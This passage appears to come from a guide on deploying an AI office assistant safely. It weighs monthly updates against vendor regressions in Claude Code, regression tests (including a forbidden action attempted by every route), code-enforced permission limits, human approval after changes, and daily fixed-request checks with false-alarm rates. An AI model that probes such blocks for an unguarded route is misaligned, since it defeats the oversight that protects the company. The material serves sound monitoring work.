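Updating monthly gives the assistant time to build up a record and helps a company avoid the vendor's mistakes. The instruction to write less was in Claude Code for four days and the bug for 15, so a company that installed updates three weeks late could have skipped both if it had noticed the fixes. A three-week delay would not have avoided the lower reasoning effort, which lasted almost five weeks. Delaying updates also postpones security fixes, so those need a faster route, with tests limited to what each fix affects.

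Automated regression tests rerun known cases after every change. For the office assistant, these would include employees who share a surname, a rule that has to survive compaction, a session left idle over lunch, and a forbidden action attempted by every route. Many of these tests can use scripted model responses, so they cost almost nothing to run. They are good at catching old faults that return, but much worse at finding new ones.

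The company needs to know less about an assistant with narrower permissions. If the assistant can only draft mail to outsiders, a worse prompt may lead to bad drafts, but the assistant can't send them. A block enforced in code also still works if the model changes, provided it covers every way the assistant could send mail. However, employees have to keep approving actions that a stable assistant might eventually have been allowed to take alone.

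The company could reasonably combine all three. It could release ordinary changes monthly, run the automatic tests on each one, and go back to requiring approval for invitations after any change to the model, the prompt, the memory handling or the permissions. To detect unannounced changes by the supplier, it could send 50 fixed requests every morning and investigate if seven or more fail. If the assistant normally succeeds 95% of the time, this would cause a false alarm about once in 85 days. A fall to 80% would set off the alarm on nine mornings out of ten, but a fall to 92% would do so on only one in ten.
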